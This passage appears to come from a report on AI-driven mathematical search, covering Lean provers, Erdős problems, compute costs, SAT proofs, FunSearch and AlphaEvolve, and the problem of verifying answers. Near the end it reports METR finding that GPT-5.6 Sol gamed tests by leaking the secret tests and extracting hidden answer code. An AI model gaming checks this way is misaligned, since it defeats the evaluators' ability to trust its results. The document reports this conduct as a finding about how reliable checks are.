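The results are best read as a tie, because the systems differ by only one problem and each has a single result. The $1.08 is also an estimate. Moalla and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model on their own computers and calculated what it would have cost at public prices, assuming how much of the input would have qualified for the discount on repeated text. Chung and colleagues do not specify how they accounted for that discount.

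Even a tie weakens the case for the blueprint, because its designers had reported a large advantage over a simple agent. The simple agent they tested used the same DeepSeek model with Lean feedback and solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample in up to 32 attempts per problem. With one long attempt at each problem, h1 solved 89% of the full set. As in the experiments on concept guidance, a weak baseline had made the guidance look more helpful than it was.

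h1 also did well against AlphaProof. On 100 research problems with known informal solutions, it matched AlphaProof's 50 proofs with a limit of about $0.30 per problem, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. A configuration error had even switched off the summaries in that run.

### Five Erdős problems, and a sixth

The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout. On five of the Erdős problems, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. Three attempts by the basic Nexus agent succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191, and the full agent 76% of the time at $317.

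Moalla and colleagues planned a comparison on six problems. On the sixth, Erdős problem 125, all sixteen h1 attempts ended when Lean stopped responding within the time limit, while the full Nexus agent solved it in half of its attempts. Because h1's failures came from its connection to Lean, they are weak evidence of whether the model could have found the proof, though a user would still have had no proof. The headline comparison omits this problem because h1 had no successful attempt whose cost could be averaged. Over all six problems, h1's success rate was 68.75% and the full agent's was 71.7%.

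Costs per success also leave out money spent on failures. If half of a system's attempts succeed at $10 each and the other half fail at $100 each, the cost per success is $10, but the system spends an average of $110 for each proof it finds. For h1, counting the failures raises the average spending on the five problems from $121 to $138. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not publish the cost of their failed attempts, so outsiders cannot make the same correction for Nexus.

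Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 statements listed as open, using the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, and settled eight. One concerns the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. h1 proved that this N grows faster than 2^k. Two of the eight statements had errors that the researchers had to correct first. They did not count h1's disproof of a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary condition. No structured system tried the same 236 statements, so this result doesn't show whether a more elaborate design would have done better.

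### OEIS Open

A larger test came from Epoch AI in August 2026. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general language models the same 492 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had tried. The models could run commands, edit files and check how much time and money they had left. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9%.

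The much simpler agent's threefold advantage doesn't settle the question, because the models were different. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the proofs in Nexus, came out about two months before GPT-5.5 and three months before Claude Opus 4.8. Mathematicians had also reviewed all 44 statements that Nexus resolved, whereas Adamczewski did not review the statements behind the new results and thinks some are probably faulty. A second checking program rejected Opus 4.8's proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect.

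The costs look similar. The general models cost $6 to $10 per resolved conjecture, and Nexus's developers privately estimate roughly $10. These figures again exclude failures. Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures and left 345 unresolved. If every failure used its full $50 budget, the total cost would be about $127 per resolved conjecture.

Adamczewski's comparisons using the same model are better evidence on agent design. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, he tried a more complex agent that could delegate work to subagents and keep a lasting memory and a task list. In another variant, the model could consult 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither improved the results, although a test of this size could miss a gain of a few percentage points.

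With a limit of $200, the best model resolved 44% of the same subset. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points.

### One long attempt against many short ones

Later steps in a long proof attempt can use information from earlier failures, as in a long chain of reasoning, and can also reuse lemmas already proved. In h1's runs on the five Erdős problems, one attempt reached an 82.5% success rate at a cost of $138, including failures. Three parallel attempts cost $202 to reach at least the same rate, even though all three stopped as soon as one found a proof.

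The summaries account for part of the advantage. Without them, h1 solved 554 PutnamBench problems instead of 598, and the average cost rose from $1.08 to $1.96. On a 100-problem subset with Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 72 problems when it summarised every ten turns, but only 50 when it summarised after every turn and 60 when it waited up to 200 turns. Frequent summaries discard useful detail and lose the discount on repeated text, while very long sessions seem to make the model less effective.

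Some successful attempts were long enough to suggest that a short limit would have missed them. One PutnamBench proof came after 1,123 summaries, and a proof of another theorem ran to 7,124 lines.

Independent attempts still help when a long one gets stuck. On Erdős problem 152, groups of six attempts succeeded 94% of the time, at an average of $535 including failures. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the PutnamBench problems in one attempt each, leaving two unsolved. Eight more attempts at each of those two produced seven proofs of one, whose statement had been corrected in the meantime, and one proof of the other. The best balance between long attempts and independent ones therefore depends on the problem and is hard to know in advance.

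### The quality of the Lean interface

The number of problems solved varies far more among simple loops than between h1 and Goedel-Architect. AxProverBase is also a simple loop, but it writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback, while h1 changes a few lines at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems and h1 solved 69.

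Many of AxProverBase's failures had little to do with mathematics. In 42% of its failed compilations, the first error was an attempt to load a library file that did not exist. On one problem from 1972, it spent $20 on 287 versions of the proof. Of these, 175 failed for this reason and another 84 failed because of syntax errors. h1 loads the whole library at the start, and solved the same problem with 20 small edits for $0.15.

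Being able to look things up also mattered, but the choice of tool did not. h1 solved 49 of the 100 problems when the model could only edit and compile its file. Adding any one search tool, or a way to test code fragments, made up most of the difference.

Persistence made a similar difference with Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic. Running Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems. It solved 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and the same model inside h1 solved 83. Claude Code sometimes stopped after Lean rejected a proof, while h1 starts another round of work after every rejection. On one problem, Claude Code submitted the same unchanged file 170 times.

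On six Erdős problems, a single attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with the same limit on each attempt. The detailed instructions included telling the model not to give up just because a problem was open.

### Hand-designed structure and guidance

Moalla and colleagues present their results as an example of Sutton's "bitter lesson". People carefully designed h1's tools, instructions and summaries but left the proof strategy to the model. The structures that didn't help enough to justify the resources they used were mostly rules about strategy, such as how to split a theorem or which outline to develop next.

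These results do not favour brute force. h1 has no separate value function, but its model evaluates unfinished work whenever it chooses which goal to attempt or when to drop an approach. It uses Lean's messages in each decision, and the summaries record what it has learned for later use. The evidence therefore counts against hand-designed structure more than against guidance. A direct test of guidance would add a learned value function to h1 while keeping the model and budget the same, but none of these studies did that. The closest is the full Nexus agent, which uses ratings. The ratings may have contributed to its savings on two of the harder Erdős problems, but the agent also had AlphaProof's help.

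Imposed structure still works better in some cases. MerLean, a system that splits theorems into smaller ones, used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove a theorem in group theory in just over three hours. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model failed after a combined 255 hours and $6,000. h1 later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the imposed structure was unnecessary for this theorem with a newer model.

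Structured systems can also be faster, because they can divide work among several models. On the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a system called Numina needed 65 hours in total and h1 needed 161. h1 cost $565, while Numina had a budget of $1,800.

The case for structure may be strongest in very long formalisations. h1 works on a single file, so it cannot coordinate a project that spans many. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured harness that turned the main results of two research papers into about 27,000 lines of Lean, proving all seven target theorems. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. But Aristotle is itself an elaborate system, and the study did not test a simple loop with the same model, so it does not show how much of the success came from the structure.

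## Which problems come within reach as search gets cheaper?

If each attempt at a problem costs c and succeeds with probability p, solving it by repeated attempts costs c/p on average. This cost falls when computing gets cheaper, models use less computation, or better models succeed more often. Price statistics for AI usually combine all three effects because they measure the cost of reaching a fixed test score.

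### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI's first price series, with data up to early 2025, tracked the cheapest model that could match an older model's score. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch fitted a trend and estimated a 40-fold fall per year. The listed prices fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year.

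Reasoning models made the price per token a poor guide to the cost of an answer, because they write many more tokens for each one. Epoch's newest series, from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), tracks the total cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. This cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

The cost of matching a given AI score falls 7 to 10-fold a year for games and 16 to 19-fold for maths, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Waiting a year therefore saves the most on tasks that AI has only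 just become able to do.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites cost-of-pass work by Erol and colleagues, which found that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME.

The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which tracked the prices of all models on sale and adjusted them for capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more for a similar price, since existing models rarely got cheaper. Zhu found no clear decline in the price of a completed task, but the task data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result.

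Epoch's series measures the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score, while Zhu's index measures how price relates to capability across the market. Someone planning a large search can choose that cheapest model, so Epoch's figure is more relevant here, provided the model does as well on the new problem as it did on the benchmark.

Part of the fall comes from better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, C, and related it to training compute, F, by

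C = k · ln F + b

Better methods raise b, so the same compute produces a more capable model. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models. The compute needed to train a model of fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to 50-fold, depending on the family used to estimate k.

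This sixfold gain is in training compute, so it makes attempts cheaper only indirectly. Better training lets a smaller model match an older, larger one, and the smaller model costs less to run.

### Why bills have grown

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best results may be getting more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, which the evaluation organisation METR measures in hours of human work, has grown exponentially for seven years. Over the same period, by Ord's figures, models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

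Ord read the costs of several agents off one of METR's charts. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240 in total, roughly 24 times as much as a 45-minute task, though it was less than three times as long. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 per hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. He called the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate.

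Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of matching their performance then falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

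Both arguments can be right. The first solution to a hard problem may need more computation than anything before it, yet cost a tenth as much a year later. People then spend the saving on harder problems or more attempts. For example, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that its quality-adjusted price index fell by 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17%, which suggests that they mostly moved to better models.

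Total use has grown even faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. According to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up*, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen because newer models use more computation on them.

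### What a tenfold price cut buys

For exhaustive search, a tenfold price cut buys very little. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by 35. Ten times as much computation adds

log 10 / log 35 ≈ 0.65

of a ply. With ideal alpha-beta pruning the search depth doubles, and so does the gain, to 1.3 plies. A thousandfold price cut adds about two plies without pruning and four with it.

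In repeated sampling, the same cut changes which problems are worth trying. If a solution is worth V, attempts pay for themselves on average when c/p is less than V, or when

p > c / V

Suppose a solution is worth $10,000 and an attempt costs $5. Attempts are worthwhile if at least one in 2,000 succeeds. At 50 cents an attempt, one in 20,000 is enough. Making the model ten times more likely to succeed on every problem would have the same effect as cutting the price tenfold.

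The price cut helps only with problems that the model has some chance of solving. The number that become worthwhile also depends on how many have a success chance between one in 2,000 and one in 20,000, which could be anywhere from none to thousands.

### How difficulty is spread

The table shows the share of problems solved after different numbers of attempts, for three made-up collections. In the first, success chances are spread evenly on a log scale from one in a million to 100%, so there are as many problems between 1% and 10% as between 0.01% and 0.1%. In the second, every problem has a success chance of one in 10,000. In the third, the chances are spread evenly on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%.

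| Attempts per problem | Even on a log scale | All one in 10,000 | Even on an ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 100 | 38% | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the first collection, the number of attempts needed to solve a problem ranges over six powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in attempts solves about a sixth of all the problems until few remain. In the second, extra attempts seem almost useless until about a thousand, and then nearly all the problems are solved at once. Early results from the second collection would give little warning of this jump.

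The disagreement over prices matters because, on a fixed budget, a 13-fold annual price cut would bring about 19% of the problems in the first collection within reach each year, while Zhu's 1.7-fold cut would bring about 4%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a general argument for expecting something like the first collection. He assumed that the difficulty of problems in a field varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. Each tenfold band of difficulty then contains a similar number of problems with a similar total value. Solving all the problems in one band takes about ten times the resources needed for the band below, but brings about the same benefit. So every doubling of the total resources spent brings roughly the same gain, which he called the law of logarithmic returns.

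The argument does not depend much on the order in which people work on the problems. Cotton-Barratt considered working on the best-value problems first, the easiest first, and all of them equally. The last is the closest to repeated sampling over a whole benchmark, and he tried it on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. With logarithmic returns, the rate of progress after 1,000 units of work should be a fifth of the rate after 200 units. In his example it was about a quarter.

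The fit was worse near the end of the list, where each remaining problem received a growing share of the work. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the rate of progress fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this matters much in research, since solving problems usually raises new ones. His law also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

A related post from the Global Priorities Project applies the idea to a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows. If the effort needed is equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effort has the same chance of reaching the solution. This no longer holds when part of the work is predictable. A task that includes 1,000 units of routine work cannot be finished with less effort than that, however lucky the rest turns out to be.

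Suppose 1,000 attempts at a problem from the first collection in the table have failed. Raising the total to 10,000 would have about a 36% chance of solving it. But if half of all the problems were impossible for the model, the chance drops to 11%, because the failures make it more likely that this problem is one of the impossible ones. A buyer who cannot tell hard problems from impossible ones should be much less willing to keep paying for attempts.

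Measurements on language models often show the power law described earlier, in which the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) after k attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out exactly when this happens. (The first author is Rylan Schaeffer, not the Jonathan Schaeffer who led the checkers proof.) They proved that a power law appears when the density of success chances near zero is proportional to

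p^(b − 1)

and that, under mild conditions, nothing else produces one. With b = 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. With b = 0.3, they leave half as many.

If success chances are spread evenly on a log scale down to some smallest chance, then b = 0. The number of problems solved grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts until attempts approach one over the smallest chance. Once attempts greatly exceed that level, the number of unsolved problems falls exponentially.

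Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on 128 maths problems and 159 prompts designed to make models break their safety rules. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate on the prompts did not follow a power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall in the average.

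They also used the spread of single-attempt success rates to predict how further attempts would help. On artificial data with a known answer, this cut the error in b roughly tenfold compared with fitting a line to the totals. However, a thousand samples are too few to tell a success chance of one in 100,000 from zero. The method therefore has to assume a shape for the spread among the hardest problems, even though what more attempts can achieve depends on those problems.

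In Adamczewski's test on open conjectures from the OEIS, the success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, if the conjectures' difficulties are spread evenly on a log scale, they span about ten orders of magnitude. His data covered only a small part of that range, so the rate may not hold across the rest of it.

### Computed proofs

Some of the largest computations in mathematics look like pure brute force. One of them settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 7,825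 cannot.

There are 2^7825, or about 10^2355, ways to colour those numbers, far too many to enumerate. Cheaper computing would hardly change that, because ten times as much computation covers only about three more numbers. Yet the calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or roughly 38,000 core-hours, which would cost less than $2,000 to rent at five cents per core-hour.

Heule and his colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of logical constraints. They represented each number's colour as a true-or-false variable and each Pythagorean triple as two constraints, one ruling out three reds and the other ruling out three blues.

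A solver can reject a colouring before completing it. If it makes 3 and 4 red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². When such deductions lead to a contradiction, the solver works out which earlier choices caused it and adds a constraint that forbids that combination. One failure can therefore rule out an enormous number of colourings that the solver has never examined.

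Before this stage, another kind of solver split the problem into about a million parts. To choose where to split, it tried colouring a number red, then blue, and measured how much each choice simplified the remaining constraints. It gave priority to numbers for which both choices simplified them a lot. The team developed heuristics specifically for this measurement and said they were important in making the calculation feasible.

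The splitting heuristic resembles a value function, but it estimates how much work a branch will take, not how likely it is to contain a solution. To prove impossibility, the solver has to close every branch anyway, so a bad estimate slows the calculation but cannot make the result wrong, as with move ordering in alpha-beta search. Evelyn Lamb, reporting on the proof for *Nature* in 2016, wrote that symmetry and other mathematical techniques had reduced the possibilities to just under a trillion. That reduced the search by a factor of more than 10^2,300, while making computers a thousand times cheaper would let the same budget cover only a thousand times as many possibilities.

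The proof filled almost 200 terabytes. The team checked it with a separate program and published a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. The proof establishes that the limit is 7,824 but gives no explanation that a person could follow.

In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) describe SAT solving as "brute reasoning". They see it as a new era for brute force and welcome proofs beyond human understanding. Their term fits better than "brute force" because the solver covers the whole search space mostly by deduction. Their argument also applies outside mathematics, since engineers use the same solvers to check that chips and software cannot enter a faulty state.

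Exponential growth still limits these methods. Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017) proved that 160 is the largest n for which five colours can colour the numbers from 1 to n with no a + b = c in a single colour. The proof took two petabytes, ten times as much as the Pythagorean one. Mathematicians had known the answer for four colours, 44, since the 1960s. For six colours the answer is at least 536, so a proof has to exclude about 10^418 colourings, compared with 10^113 for five. A tenfold cut in the price of compute would barely offset that increase, though a new way to simplify the problem might help a great deal.

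### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

SAT solvers work well when a problem translates into simple constraints. Google DeepMind's FunSearch instead searches for computer programs that construct good solutions (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*).

One of their targets was the cap set problem, which starts with all the points whose n coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. The goal is to choose as many points as possible without choosing three on a line, where lines wrap around the edges of the grid. With eight coordinates there are 3^8 = 6,561 points, so there are 2^6561 possible selections. The researchers avoided searching these directly by writing a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. FunSearch's language model had to write only the short function that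 sets the priorities.

FunSearch repeatedly gave the model a few of the best functions so far and prompted it to write a better one. A scoring program ran the new function and counted the points in the resulting set. If the function worked, FunSearch added it to a database and drew later examples from there, favoring high scores. The database kept several separate populations so that one early success would not take over the whole search, and FunSearch regularly replaced the weakest populations with copies from the strongest.

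After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Most of the million functions were useless, as in a brute-force search, and the process could tolerate so many failures because scoring was automatic and took little compute. But the search was also guided by the model's training, which made its proposals resemble sensible programs, and by the scores, which determined which programs it was given next. Short programs also tend to produce highly regular sets, so searching through programs favours the structure that good cap sets often have.

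AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from one short function to entire programs of hundreds of lines. It uses stronger language models, and its developers say that thousands of samples are enough where FunSearch needed millions. Each sample could therefore cost up to about a thousand times as much without raising the total cost.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method of this general kind had needed 49 since Volker Strassen's work in 1969. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

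The developers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In one version, the model always started from the same original program instead of from the best programs found so far, which is close to plain repeated sampling. It did worse on both test tasks. A version that used only a small language model also did worse. On these problems, guidance from the scores and a stronger language model each improved the results, and neither made up for the lack of the other.

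Both systems need a score that distinguishes a slightly better answer from a slightly worse one. Matrix multiplication and cap sets provide one. In the cap set problem, for example, a set of 500 points is closer to the record than a set of 480. A yes-or-no question doesn't provide such a score, and a score with loopholes rewards programs that exploit them.

### A test that program enumeration partly solved

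In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to be easy for people but not solvable by memorising answers or by heavy computation.

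In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by enumeration. It combined 142 hand-written operations on grids, such as cropping, reflecting or filling a shape, in many ways and kept the combinations that reproduced all the example pairs. The organisers later found that the competition's entries had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, and concluded that many puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force program search.

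This enumeration needed no training on ARC, but the author's knowledge determined which programs it could express. With 142 operations, there are about 2.9 million chains of three and 407 million chains of four. Ten times as much computation makes the chain less than half an operation longer, so choosing operations that shorten the answer helps far more.

A language model can supply that choice. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and tested them on the example pairs. This solved about half the puzzles in a public set. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Enumerating Python programs of that length without a model would be infeasible.

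OpenAI's o3 went further in December 2024. An early version scored 75.7% on a hidden set, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The score rose by about five points for each tenfold increase in computation, so at this stage the better model mattered much more than the extra attempts.

Chollet and his colleagues released a new version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. They removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and added ones that require several interacting rules. The 2020 winner's program scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Faster computers would not have restored its earlier score, because its operations could express the new rules only at great length or not at all. Language models also did badly at first but have since improved greatly, without anyone writing new grid operations for them.

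### The successful run and all the others

Reports of a cheap AI discovery often give only the cost of the attempt that worked. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the model's search for security flaws in widely used software, also gives the cost of the failed attempts. In one project, the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The successful run cost less than $50, but Anthropic had made about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. Anthropic warned that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

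If that flaw had been the only useful result, it would have cost about $20,000, at least 400 times as much as the successful run alone. But the thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If the total was 40, for example, the average cost would be about $500 per finding. That average is the right figure for someone looking for any flaw worth fixing, but someone who needed this particular flaw should count the cost of nearly all the runs.

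Even if we know the full cost of the search, we cannot tell what a repeat would cost. Suppose exactly one of the thousand runs found the flaw, at an average of $20 a run. The observed success rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly range from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the expected cost of finding the same flaw again would be between about $3,600 and $790,000.

Selective reporting adds another bias. If a company searches a hundred programs and describes only the most impressive discovery, any estimate of what such discoveries usually cost should include the cost of searching the other ninety-nine. The same applies when OpenAI and others announce mathematical proofs and give the cost of a successful attempt without saying how many problems they tried and how many attempts they made.

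## What happens when answers are slow or costly to check?

A search that makes thousands of attempts needs a way to throw out the failures. Lean does this almost perfectly for proofs, and a short scoring program does it for cap sets. Most questions have no such check. A test may pass some wrong answers, an expert may need days to read one solution, or testing an idea may require an expensive experiment.

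### How false positives add up

Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers are right. A check passes all of those, but it also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 1% of answers are right (p) and the check accepts 5% of the wrong ones (f), about 17% of the accepted answers are right. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The check accepts all 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones.

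Drawing more answers does not raise this share, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers grow in proportion. A better model that gets 10% of its answers right raises the share to 69%. Adding a second check with the same 5% error rate to the original model helps even more if the two checks' errors are independent, since f falls to 0.25% and the share rises to 80%. If the second check accepts the same wrong answers as the first, it does not raise the share.

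Half the accepted answers are right when f, the share of wrong answers that pass the check, roughly equals p, the share of attempts that are right. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the check can therefore pass no more than about one wrong answer in 10,000 if half the accepted answers are to be right. If f stayed at 5%, only about one accepted answer in 500 would be right. Cheap attempts make such problems practical to solve only if the check is this accurate.

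Otherwise, someone has to sort through the accepted answers. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and an expert review costs $200. In the first example, each right answer takes 100 attempts and about six reviews, which cost $1,290 in total. Cutting the price of an attempt to ten cents saves only $90.

### Imperfect tests for computer programs

The usual check on generated code is a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often wrong programs pass such tests. They sampled many programs for each task in two sets of simple programming problems, then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed the original ones.

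One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For some of them, the share of passing programs that were actually correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. These models cannot match GPT-4o by sampling until a program passes, however many attempts they make. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would remove much of it.

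Extra attempts can also do harm. As the limit on attempts rises, the search solves the easy tasks first, leaving hard tasks on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts right and no wrong programs passing the check. On the other half, 1% of attempts are right and 4% are wrong but pass. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts per task. With no limit, the search would return a program for every task, but 40% of them would be wrong and the harm would outweigh the benefit.

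At the same cost ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts were free. When wrong programs cost less, the best limit was much higher for some models.

Those models wrote wrong programs by accident, but newer ones sometimes exploit the check. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. So f depends on the model as well as the check, and an f measured on ordinary mistakes can be far too low for a model that looks for loopholes.

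### A sweep of 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a language model checks them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed this check, and mathematicians then graded them.

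| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for a statement Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, but already solved in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, 13 (6.5%) were meaningfully correct. If the automatic check rejected no meaningfully correct answers, it passed about 28% of the rest. Nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected, so some of those may have been correct too. For that reason, and because eight of the 13 problems were not really open, 13 out of 700 is not Aletheia's success rate on open problems.

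The longest and hardest step for the mathematicians was finding out whether a solution was already known. Aletheia's answer to problem 397 resembled a question from a 2012 contest to select China's olympiad team. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. As the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, its count of new solutions fell from nine to five. Feng and colleagues described their classification as at best an upper bound on novelty, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, from November 2026, counts four new solutions.

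They judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. But experts have little time, and these problems had been neglected for years. A sweep in which most answers fail can still be useful if it finds such problems and the results are worth the time spent grading.

Lean would have caught the flawed proofs, but not the 50 misreadings or the eight old results. Checking the statement before the search starts can avoid some of this waste. In *LeanMarathon*, a separate agent compares each target theorem with its Lean version before other agents try to prove anything. *LeanMarathon* treats a valid proof of the wrong theorem as the most wasteful kind of failure, because all the work that led to it is lost.

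### How much work it takes to referee ten problems

First Proof, a project led by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are known to their authors but unpublished. The first round, in February 2026, let anyone submit solutions and had no formal grading. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

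For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited thirty expert referees. Four AI systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions, because one attempt failed for technical reasons. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

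The best of four AI systems solved six of ten mathematics problems, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Nature*). Together, the four systems solved seven. Someone who ran all four could reach that total only by working out which solutions were right, and in this test that took referees.

The referees met for two days. If all thirty were there throughout, they spent a total of 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts cost about $12 per problem. A more elaborate harness built on the same model cost about $480 per problem, but even that may be less than the cost of the expert time needed to judge the result.

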